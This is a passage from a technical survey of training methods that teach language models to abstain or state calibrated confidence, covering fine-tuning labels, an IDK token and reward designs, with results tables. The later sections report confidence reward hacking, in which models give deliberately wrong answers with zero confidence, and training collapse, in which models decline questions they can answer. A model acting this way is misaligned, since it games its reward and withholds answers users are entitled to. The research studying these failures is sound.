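| ParaRel, new subjects | 30.2% | 76.1% | 69.0% | 34.5% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 42.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 41.4% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48.3% | 67.3% | 62.5% | 47.6% |

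The last two columns separate choosing questions well from learning new answers. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the original model answered 41.5% of all questions correctly, but 78.5% of those the tuned model answered, so the tuned model chose well. It chose less well on MMLU, where the 3-billion-parameter model was no better than chance before training. After training, it answered only 6% of the familiar-subject questions and got just 22% of those right.

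Such tuning also makes the model give fewer right answers. Out of 1,000 ParaRel questions on familiar subjects, the tuned 13-billion-parameter model would get 383 right and 57 wrong, while the same model fine-tuned only on true answers would get 665 right and 335 wrong.

The main method avoids discarding true answers and gives the user a confidence score combining the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method by average precision, the share of answers scoring above a threshold that are right, averaged over thresholds. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the gains were larger than three points, all with the 13-billion-parameter model. In two of those three, that model had scored below the 7-billion-parameter version after ordinary fine-tuning, so part of the gain reflects a poor baseline.

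The models trained this way also declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, including one about the lifespan of an invented animal. Models given ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35%. But the test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything unfamiliar would have done just as well.

### Noisy and outdated labels

Grading one answer per question gives only a rough measure of what a model knows. If a model guesses at random on 1,000 questions with four options, it gets about 250 right, and the procedure treats all of those as known. The procedure can also treat a known question as unknown if the model gives the right answer in an unexpected format.

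In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a probe to remove doubtful examples. They trained the probe on a model's hidden states for 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether the model's answer was right. They then applied it to further questions, kept only the quarter on which the probe was most certain, and used its predictions as the labels. On a 100-point score that combines answering and abstaining, this raised R-Tuning's result on trivia from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3 8B. With the probe's labels but no filtering, the scores were 75.7 and 73.3, so relabelling alone helped only Llama, while adding the filter improved both models.

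A label that is correct at the start can also become wrong during training. Suppose a model fails a question and the developer sets its target to "I don't know". Fine-tuning on other questions may then make the model better at retrieving facts, or at giving them in the expected form, until it can answer the original question. The target is still "I don't know", so training now penalises the right answer.

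In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then scored all the questions again. Before the fine-tuning, the model gave the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. Afterwards, that probability was higher on 69% of them. This figure overstates how often "I don't know" stopped being a sensible target, because it counts even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12. On trivia questions, where the score was the share of ten attempts that were right, it rose on only 12% to 23%, depending on how long the fine-tuning lasted.

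Leaving the improved questions out of the "I don't know" examples had a modest effect. On MMLU, wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 18.4% of all questions, and right answers from 63.9% to 62.1%. On trivia, both fell by about two points. If outdated labels were the main reason that tuned models decline to answer too often, right answers should have risen.

A developer can instead update the labels as training proceeds. *REIN* (2026) samples several attempts from the current model and counts a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one is right. The extra sampling may not be worthwhile in a short training run. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) studied a related task, in which models learn to predict their own behaviour, and found that refreshing the labels over about 250 steps took 25% to 60% more time and brought no improvement. *KARL* (2026) points out that each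 new model also needs its own labels.

### A token for doubt

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave doubt a place in the model's vocabulary. They added a new token, IDK, and continued training on ordinary text, with no questions or graded answers. At each position in the text, the next token serves as the right answer. When the model's top prediction is wrong, the loss is

−(1 − λ) log p(right token) − λ log p(IDK),

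where

λ = Π × [1 − p(right token) / p(top token)].

The constant Π limits how much of the target can go to IDK, and the researchers set it to ½. When the top prediction is right, λ is zero and the loss becomes

−log p(right token) − log(1 − p(IDK)),

whose second term discourages unnecessary doubt.

If the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5, "France" 0.2 and IDK 0.01, then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for IDK. With this target held fixed, the gradients are +0.5 for "Germany", −0.5 for "France" and −0.29 for IDK, so a training step lowers the logit for "Germany" and raises the logits for "France" and IDK.

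IDK can be the model's top prediction even though the right token always keeps at least half of the target. This can happen when the model can't tell similar cases apart. For example, suppose ten obscure people have ten different birthplaces, and the model can't link any of their names to a place. If λ is 0.3 in each case, the average target is 0.07 for each birthplace and 0.3 for IDK, because IDK is the only target that all ten cases share. IDK is then the best single prediction for the group.

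Outlier exposure and label smoothing also move part of the target away from one label, but they spread it over the existing labels. Spreading probability evenly would ruin a generative model by making it choose words at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A separate IDK token can take nearly all the probability, like the extra outlier label in Abbas and colleagues' classifiers, and a program can easily detect it and block the answer. Label smoothing also applies to every example, while λ is zero whenever the model's top prediction is right.

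The separate token doesn't fully solve the problem of wording. If a sentence could continue with either "large" or "big", the model may be penalised for choosing the wrong synonym, and part of the target goes to IDK even though the model isn't missing any facts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may not suit every token and suggest applying it mainly to names and other factual words.

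They trained Mistral 7B this way on about a billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and tested it on facts rewritten as incomplete sentences. Precision here is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly. The table compares IDK training with two methods that leave the model unchanged. One blocks answers whose first token has a low probability. The other samples several answers and abstains unless more than half mean the same thing.

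| Method | Trivia: precision | Trivia: recall | PopQA: precision | PopQA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Probability threshold | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Agreement in meaning | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| IDK training | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On trivia, the IDK token removed more than half of the errors without reducing right answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 5.7% of all questions, but right answers fell by 15 points. The researchers describe the losses in recall as small, which doesn't fit that result. Checking whether several answers agree in meaning came close to IDK training on most of the five sets of facts they tested, but the model has to answer every question several times.

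Training Mistral on the same text with the ordinary loss left its results almost unchanged, so the gain didn't come from the additional text. When the IDK loss was used without the limit Π and the penalty for needless doubt, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. Even with both, training failed on two models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and its gradients enormous. Continued training on a billion tokens also takes far more computing than fine-tuning on a few thousand questions.

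### Labels from the model's own uncertainty

The IDK method needs no graded answers because ordinary text supplies the next token. For question answering, a developer can use the model's own uncertainty to choose which questions it should decline. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a version named R-Tuning-U. They sampled ten answers to each question, calculated the entropy of the answer frequencies, and added "I am unsure" to the training examples for the half of the questions with the highest entropy. The training text still included the true answers. In 8 of 12 comparisons, the resulting model ranked answers better than one trained with labels based on correctness. In all 12, it also did better than measuring agreement among ten answers from an ordinarily fine-tuned model at test time.

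R-Tuning-U counts differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing, so it suits only short answers. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning instead. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that, given the question, each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy calculated from each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that are all worded differently have an ordinary entropy of 2.30, but if eight of them mean Paris and two mean Lyon, their semantic entropy is only 0.50.

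The researchers used Llama 3 8B and 2,000 training questions from each of four datasets. Questions with entropy above a threshold got the target "I don't know the answer", and the others kept the model's own answer. To compare methods, they calculated a distance from a perfect model,

√[(I² + (N − C)²) / (2N²)],

where I is the number of wrong answers, C the number of right ones and N the number of questions. Answering everything correctly scores 0, answering everything wrongly scores 1 and never answering scores 0.71.

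| Test | Original model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, familiar dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, familiar dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.428 |
| Full sentences, new dataset | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, new dataset | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.473 |

Tjandra and colleagues report that their method reduces hallucination by up to 30.1%, but that figure is relative to R-Tuning-U on full sentences, where R-Tuning-U works badly. Compared with the original model, their method reduced the distance by about 4% for full sentences and 8% to 10% for short answers. R-Tuning left the model worse than before in three of the four rows, perhaps because the training sets were small and the researchers used LoRA with a low rank.

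The method also uses some labels. Tjandra and colleagues trained a model at each of nine thresholds and chose the best using questions with known answers. The results also depended on which model judged meaning. The table gives results with Llama 3 70B, which is far larger than the model being trained. With a small model as the judge, the distance for full sentences was 0.411 on the familiar dataset, worse than with no training.

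Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used a simpler signal, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens before fine-tuning, which requires only one answer per question. They set the training target to "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest averages and kept the model's own answer for the rest. They trained a second set of models using correctness labels instead. The training and test sets each had 700 questions, with no people or things in common, and the researchers set the label-free method to answer about as many questions as the labelled one.

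| Model | Wrong answers, original model | Wrong answers, correctness labels | Wrong answers, own probabilities | Coverage, own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

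The percentages of wrong answers count only the questions a model answered. Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two kinds of training, but the test could easily have missed one. At 8% coverage, the smallest Qwen model answered about 56 questions and got 16 wrong, so its true error rate could be more than ten points higher or lower. The agreement across six models is better evidence. In a smaller test, giving the low-confidence questions more weight in training, instead of replacing their answers, didn't reduce errors. This suggests the abstention targets caused the improvement.

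Token probabilities can't reveal errors the model is confident about. On those questions, the method trains the model to repeat its own wrong answer, which reinforces the error, whereas correctness labels would at least mark the answer as wrong. The researchers report that 36% of all questions received wrong answers that token probabilities didn't flag. That figure must come from a setting at which the models answered far more questions, because wrong answers in the table amount to at most 7% of all questions.

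### Learning from one problem with a missing premise

A model may already detect when a question lacks a necessary fact. *AbstentionOPSD* builds on this with a single arithmetic problem that gives a payphone call's price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not before it. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The student is the same model without the instruction.

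The student writes 32 attempts at the problem. At every token of each attempt, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, and it minimises the average over tokens of

Σ p_student(v) × log[p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)],

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the student is about to assume a price, with a probability of 0.9 for going on and 0.1 for stopping, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The loss at that point is 0.55. Where the two agree it is zero, so most of the learning happens where the student starts to invent something. The program repeats this for ten steps, with fresh attempts each time.

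The test had 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of answerable questions the model got right, then the percentage of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

| Model | Original | With the instruction | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.7 / 53.5 | 82.6 / 69.6 | 85.3 / 67.1 | 83.8 / 64.1 |
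| Qwen3 4B | 90.6 / 47.0 | 90.3 / 74.8 | 90.0 / 76.7 | 87.1 / 86.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.1 / 47.8 | 90.0 / 78.7 | 91.5 / 79.0 | 89.1 / 85.9 |

For the two larger models, training on one problem led to more abstention than training on 1,120, with a loss of about three points on answerable questions. The larger set included answerable problems, on which student and teacher mostly agree, so there is little to learn from them. Trained only on 672 unanswerable problems, the 4-billion-parameter model had an overall accuracy of 86.0%, almost the same as the 86.6% it reached with the payphone problem.

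The payphone problem was also the most successful of the single examples tested on that model. Four others, chosen because the student and teacher disagreed strongly or moderately on them, gave an overall accuracy of 81.7% to 83.9%, about the same as the instruction alone (81.9%). Two with very little disagreement gave no real improvement. One example can therefore be enough, but whether it beats a large dataset depends on which example is used.

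A control experiment shows that the training worked only when the problem lacked a necessary fact. When the researchers put the initial price back into the payphone problem and repeated the training, the model abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, no more than before training. Training on short prompts without mathematics, such as one asking which option someone chose under an unstated rule, raised the rate to 76.7% on average.

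The training seems to have changed how the model responded to a missing fact more than whether it detected one. The original 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning identified the missing fact on 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316 (43%). After training, its reasoning identified the missing fact on 356 questions, and it gave an unsupported answer to 16 of those (4.5%). A probe trained on the original model's hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training.

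Ten steps were too many for the smallest model, whose overall accuracy reached 80.4% at the fourth step and then fell to 73.1%. All the models came from one family and had at most 8 billion parameters. The method needs no graded answers, but it depends on a teacher that abstains when told it may. If the model is highly confident in a false birthday, the instruction is unlikely to make the teacher abstain, and the student then has nothing to learn from the comparison.

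## How can rewards train a model to report doubt or decline?

A reward can correct a model that is confident in a false birthday, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The attempts come from the current model, so they reflect what it currently knows, and nobody has to decide in advance which hard questions it should decline. What the model learns depends on how the program scores a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

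### Why guessing pays

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that abstention is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

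Suppose a model tries a question eight times. It answers correctly twice, answers incorrectly four times and abstains twice, so the average reward is 0.25. Abstentions and incorrect answers both score 0, which is below the average, so training makes both less likely.

Tests create the same incentive for developers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

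The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target t in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explains that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. With t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points. This penalty comes from setting the threshold λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solving for λ. One model can then score best at every target, because the prompt states which one applies. If the prompt doesn't state the target, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a model that answers more readily scores higher under others.

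In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method for reducing errors under different scoring rules. A model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When only accuracy counted, the method lowered the scores of all four leading models they tested. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated the scoring and an error lost 1 point, the method raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. They also report small gains when errors carried no penalty, but for that case they switched to a version that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

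Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use. Their scoring also treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1937". Stating a threshold doesn't make a model follow it, as these four models showed when they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Models probably need training, and therefore a different reward, to follow a threshold.

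### How ordinary rewards reduce refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the usual reward affects refusals. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a prompt that told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test set. Afterward it declined 8%, and the other three models each declined 1% or less.

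The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by editing real problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact or adding an impossible condition. The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Each table cell gives the result of ordinary training first, then the result of training with the unanswerable problems.

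| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths (UMWP) | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Accuracy, school maths | Accuracy, competition maths (AMC 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

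The smallest model's average refusal rate hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set, when it jumped to about 90%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable problems more. With half of the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The losses on AMC 2023 are less certain because that test has only 40 problems, though the researchers averaged eight runs.

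Song and colleagues argue that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also made them refuse more factual questions. But all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored even better. The training labels were also imperfect, since about 13% of o3-mini's edits in a sample the researchers checked by hand had not produced a proper unanswerable problem.

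A more basic limitation is that this reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer on a sound problem, so the model does better by guessing. The training can teach a model to notice that a problem lacks a fact, but it gives the model no incentive to decline a sound problem that it will probably get wrong.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One way to handle likely errors is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, then reward it for how accurate that confidence is. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated confidence q against whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if a model whose answer has probability p of being right gets its best expected score by stating q = p, and strictly proper if every other value of q gives a worse expected score.

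The Brier score is strictly proper. The loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Its derivative with respect to q is

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p).

The average loss falls as the stated confidence q rises toward p, the answer's chance of being right, and grows once q passes p, so it is smallest at q = p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.21, while 0.9 gives 0.57.

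Some natural alternatives fail this test. If the loss were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be p + (1 − 2p)q. For p = 0.3 that is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. A model trained this way would learn to state a confidence of 0 for every answer with less than an even chance of being correct and 1 for every answer with more.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward in a method they named RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

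reward = outcome − (q − outcome)².

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The first term is highest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence is accurate. The model therefore can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but whose chances are easier to judge.

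The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have to guess. The table compares RLCR with the usual reward. For the third row, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to estimate whether the first model's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over six question sets that they hadn't used for training.

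| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the usual reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made the stated confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy. It also beat the second model, which takes much more computing to train and run. However, its calibration error of 0.21 on the unfamiliar question sets is still large, and a user who set a confidence threshold of 0.9 could not count on 90% accuracy.

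On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36. A reasoning model's reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, which raises the token probabilities. In mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Preparing the model with 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further but considerably reduced accuracy on other subjects.

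*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score instead, which gives a reward of ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. It penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer loses 2.3 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, while the Brier losses are 0.81 and 0.98. At a confidence of 1 the loss would be infinite, so the researchers capped confidence just below 1.

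Bani-Harouni and colleagues train only the model's confidence. The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and then rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10. Before training, it answered 63% of trivia questions correctly, but its ratings had a calibration error of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. Measuring agreement among repeated answers did far better without any training, with a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821, but it requires many runs per question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved the calibration of the ratings, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data. PPO-M, an earlier method that trains a reward model to give higher scores to confidence that matches correctness, had a calibration error of 0.326 on the same trivia questions, which is hardly better than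 no training.

### When the reward pays for wrong answers

Keeping the answer fixed also prevents the model from improving its score by giving wrong answers on purpose. When the Brier score is the only reward, the lowest expected loss for an answer with chance p of being correct is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an answer with an even chance and zero for one that is certain to be wrong. If training can change the answer too, the model does best by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, named this behaviour confidence reward hacking and tested which rewards cause it.

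Adding a reward for right answers prevents it only if that reward is large enough. If the Brier loss counts k times, a model that states its true confidence expects

p − k × p(1 − p).

With k = 1, as in RLCR, the expected reward is p², which is never negative. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores higher than an honest attempt is expected to, because it scores zero. If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, the same thing happens when p is below about 65%.

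The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct after training with five of these rewards. The reading questions are HotpotQA questions from which the researchers removed some paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy reading questions | Hard reading questions | Easier problems in DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answers and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
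| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right answers and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training, some models were replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The DeepMath models gave up on problems that the same model could otherwise solve about half the time, which is harder to defend than abstaining on a question with a 20% chance of success. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model got 66% right, the two flawed rewards that included right answers lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. This fits the calculation, since 66% is just above both thresholds.

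A reward can pass the mathematical test and still train a model poorly. Another reward in the study assigns q to a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) to a wrong one. It gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly, but accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems still fell to 33.1%. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under their sound rewards as largely similar to accuracy under the usual reward, which is true of most of them but not of this one.

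They also designed rewards that are strictly proper but penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The Brier score penalises both equally. In nearly all their experiments, the trained models leaned towards the error that the reward penalised less. A developer who especially wants to avoid confident errors could therefore choose a reward that tolerates some underconfidence, although the reward that did so badly on DeepMath was of this kind.

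### Rewarding the decision to answer

A developer can also leave out the confidence number and reward the decision to answer or abstain. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.25. The abstentions score above that average, so training makes them more likely. A model that maximised this reward would answer whenever its chance of being right was above one half.

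Reinforced Hesitation, which Mohamadi, Wang and Li proposed in the same year, changes the penalty λ for different uses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that one model lacks the capacity to be optimal for every penalty at once.

These designs are practical because the output needs no further processing and the reward covers any question the model is likely to get wrong, including one with no right answer if the program marks every answer to it as wrong. But the expected reward only shows what a perfect learner would end up doing. Gradient training takes small steps from wherever the model starts, and it can stall before reaching that behavior.

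### How a penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty for errors can make a model decline nearly everything, including questions it could answer. Let a be the model's probability of answering a question rather than abstaining, and v the logit behind it. If the answer would be right with chance q, the expected reward is a × m, where

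m = q(1 + λ) − λ

is the expected score for answering. The gradient with respect to v is

a(1 − a) × m.

If λ = 9 and half of the training questions have q = 0.95 while the other half have q = 0.2, answering gains 0.5 points on average for the first half and loses 7 for the second. The model should answer the first half and decline the second. But the same weights control the decision for all questions, and at the start of training the model may barely distinguish the two halves. The large losses then outweigh the small gains, and training lowers the probability of answering for both halves.

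The factor a(1 − a) shrinks as a approaches zero. For the questions with q = 0.95, the gradient that should restore answering is 0.125 when a is 0.5 and only 0.005 when a is 0.01. If a is 0.01 and the model makes eight attempts at a question, there is a 92% chance that all eight are abstentions. All eight then earn zero, so none is better or worse than the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. It can learn that answering earns more than abstaining only if at least one attempt is an answer.

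Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and one might expect this to pull a silenced model back. If v₀ is the original logit, the gradient of that penalty is proportional to

a(1 − a) × (v − v₀),

so it fades along with the reward's gradient. The training log gives no warning either. In the example, the average reward starts near −3.25 and climbs to zero as the model goes silent, which looks like steady improvement.

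The collapse happens only when answering everything loses points on average, the questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and the model itself chooses whether to abstain during training. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate adjustable logit for each question would settle close to the right decisions. They also point out that the first condition is common, since most leading models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience, where an error loses only 1 point.

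Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, adds another problem because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer that loses 9 points. The average is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so the wrong answer gets a value of −2.65. If the answer had lost 1 point, the average and standard deviation would both be nine times smaller, and the value would still be −2.65. Once answers are rare, every penalty works like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Training then encourages answers with a 60% chance of being right, even though abstaining would score better on average under the stated rule.

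The researchers tested the theory by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, on which answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 other questions, which it could answer reliably, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

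A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, although it partly recovered after more than 6,000. By then its median probability of answering was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it was still unlikely to answer many questions. This was a single run. The experiments also required the first token to be either "answer" or "refuse", and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the first condition. They haven't shown that a chatbot that abstains in its own words would stop answering in the same way.

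TruthRL reportedly reduced errors without making the model refuse excessively. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this is compatible with their theory. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so GRPO's rescaling can't distort it. Its training questions may also have been easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average, which is a reasonable guess about the data.

As a remedy, they have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and apply a threshold only afterwards. The reward is the Brier score plus a bonus for a correct answer, much as in RLCR, but they recommend a bonus greater than 1. With RLCR's bonus of exactly 1, the expected reward is p², where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The slope of p² is zero at p = 0, so a model with no chance of answering a question correctly gets no incentive to improve.

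With a bonus of 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, while its Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A probe on the hidden states supplied the confidence in these runs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the remedy works when the model writes its confidence itself.

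### One model for every confidence target

He and colleagues returned to Kalai and colleagues' proposal and trained a single model to follow whatever target p the prompt states. In an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, Wu and colleagues picked a random target for each training question and set the penalty at p/(1 − p), but the model ignored the target. They blamed the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

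He and colleagues found a simpler cause, which is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The penalty cancels out in every group that contains only two different rewards, as it did in the example of seven abstentions and one wrong answer. If a share ρ of the attempts has the higher reward, those attempts get the value √[(1 − ρ)/ρ] and the rest get −√[ρ/(1 − ρ)], and neither formula contains the penalty p. The penalty's size affects the values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

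Their method, RLEC, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That exposes a second problem, because the penalty is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. They therefore multiply every reward by (1 − p)ᵇ. If the answer is right with chance q, the expected reward for answering becomes

(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − p),

which is positive exactly when q is above p, whatever the value of b. At a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9 when b = 0, against 0.1 and 0.9 when b = 1. Training starts with b = 0, where the targets differ most in their effect, and raises it steadily to 1.

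They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, and tested them on eight benchmarks. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from 68% to 81%. Changing the target hardly affected models trained with TruthRL's reward or by Wu and colleagues' method. It also stopped affecting models trained with RLEC when the researchers restored division by the standard deviation.

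RLEC trains abstention as a choice, which Che and colleagues warn against, but its model didn't collapse into always abstaining. This may be because answering kept earning rewards, so the model never stopped trying it. A tenth of the training questions had a target of 0, where answering can't score worse than abstaining, and many others had low targets.

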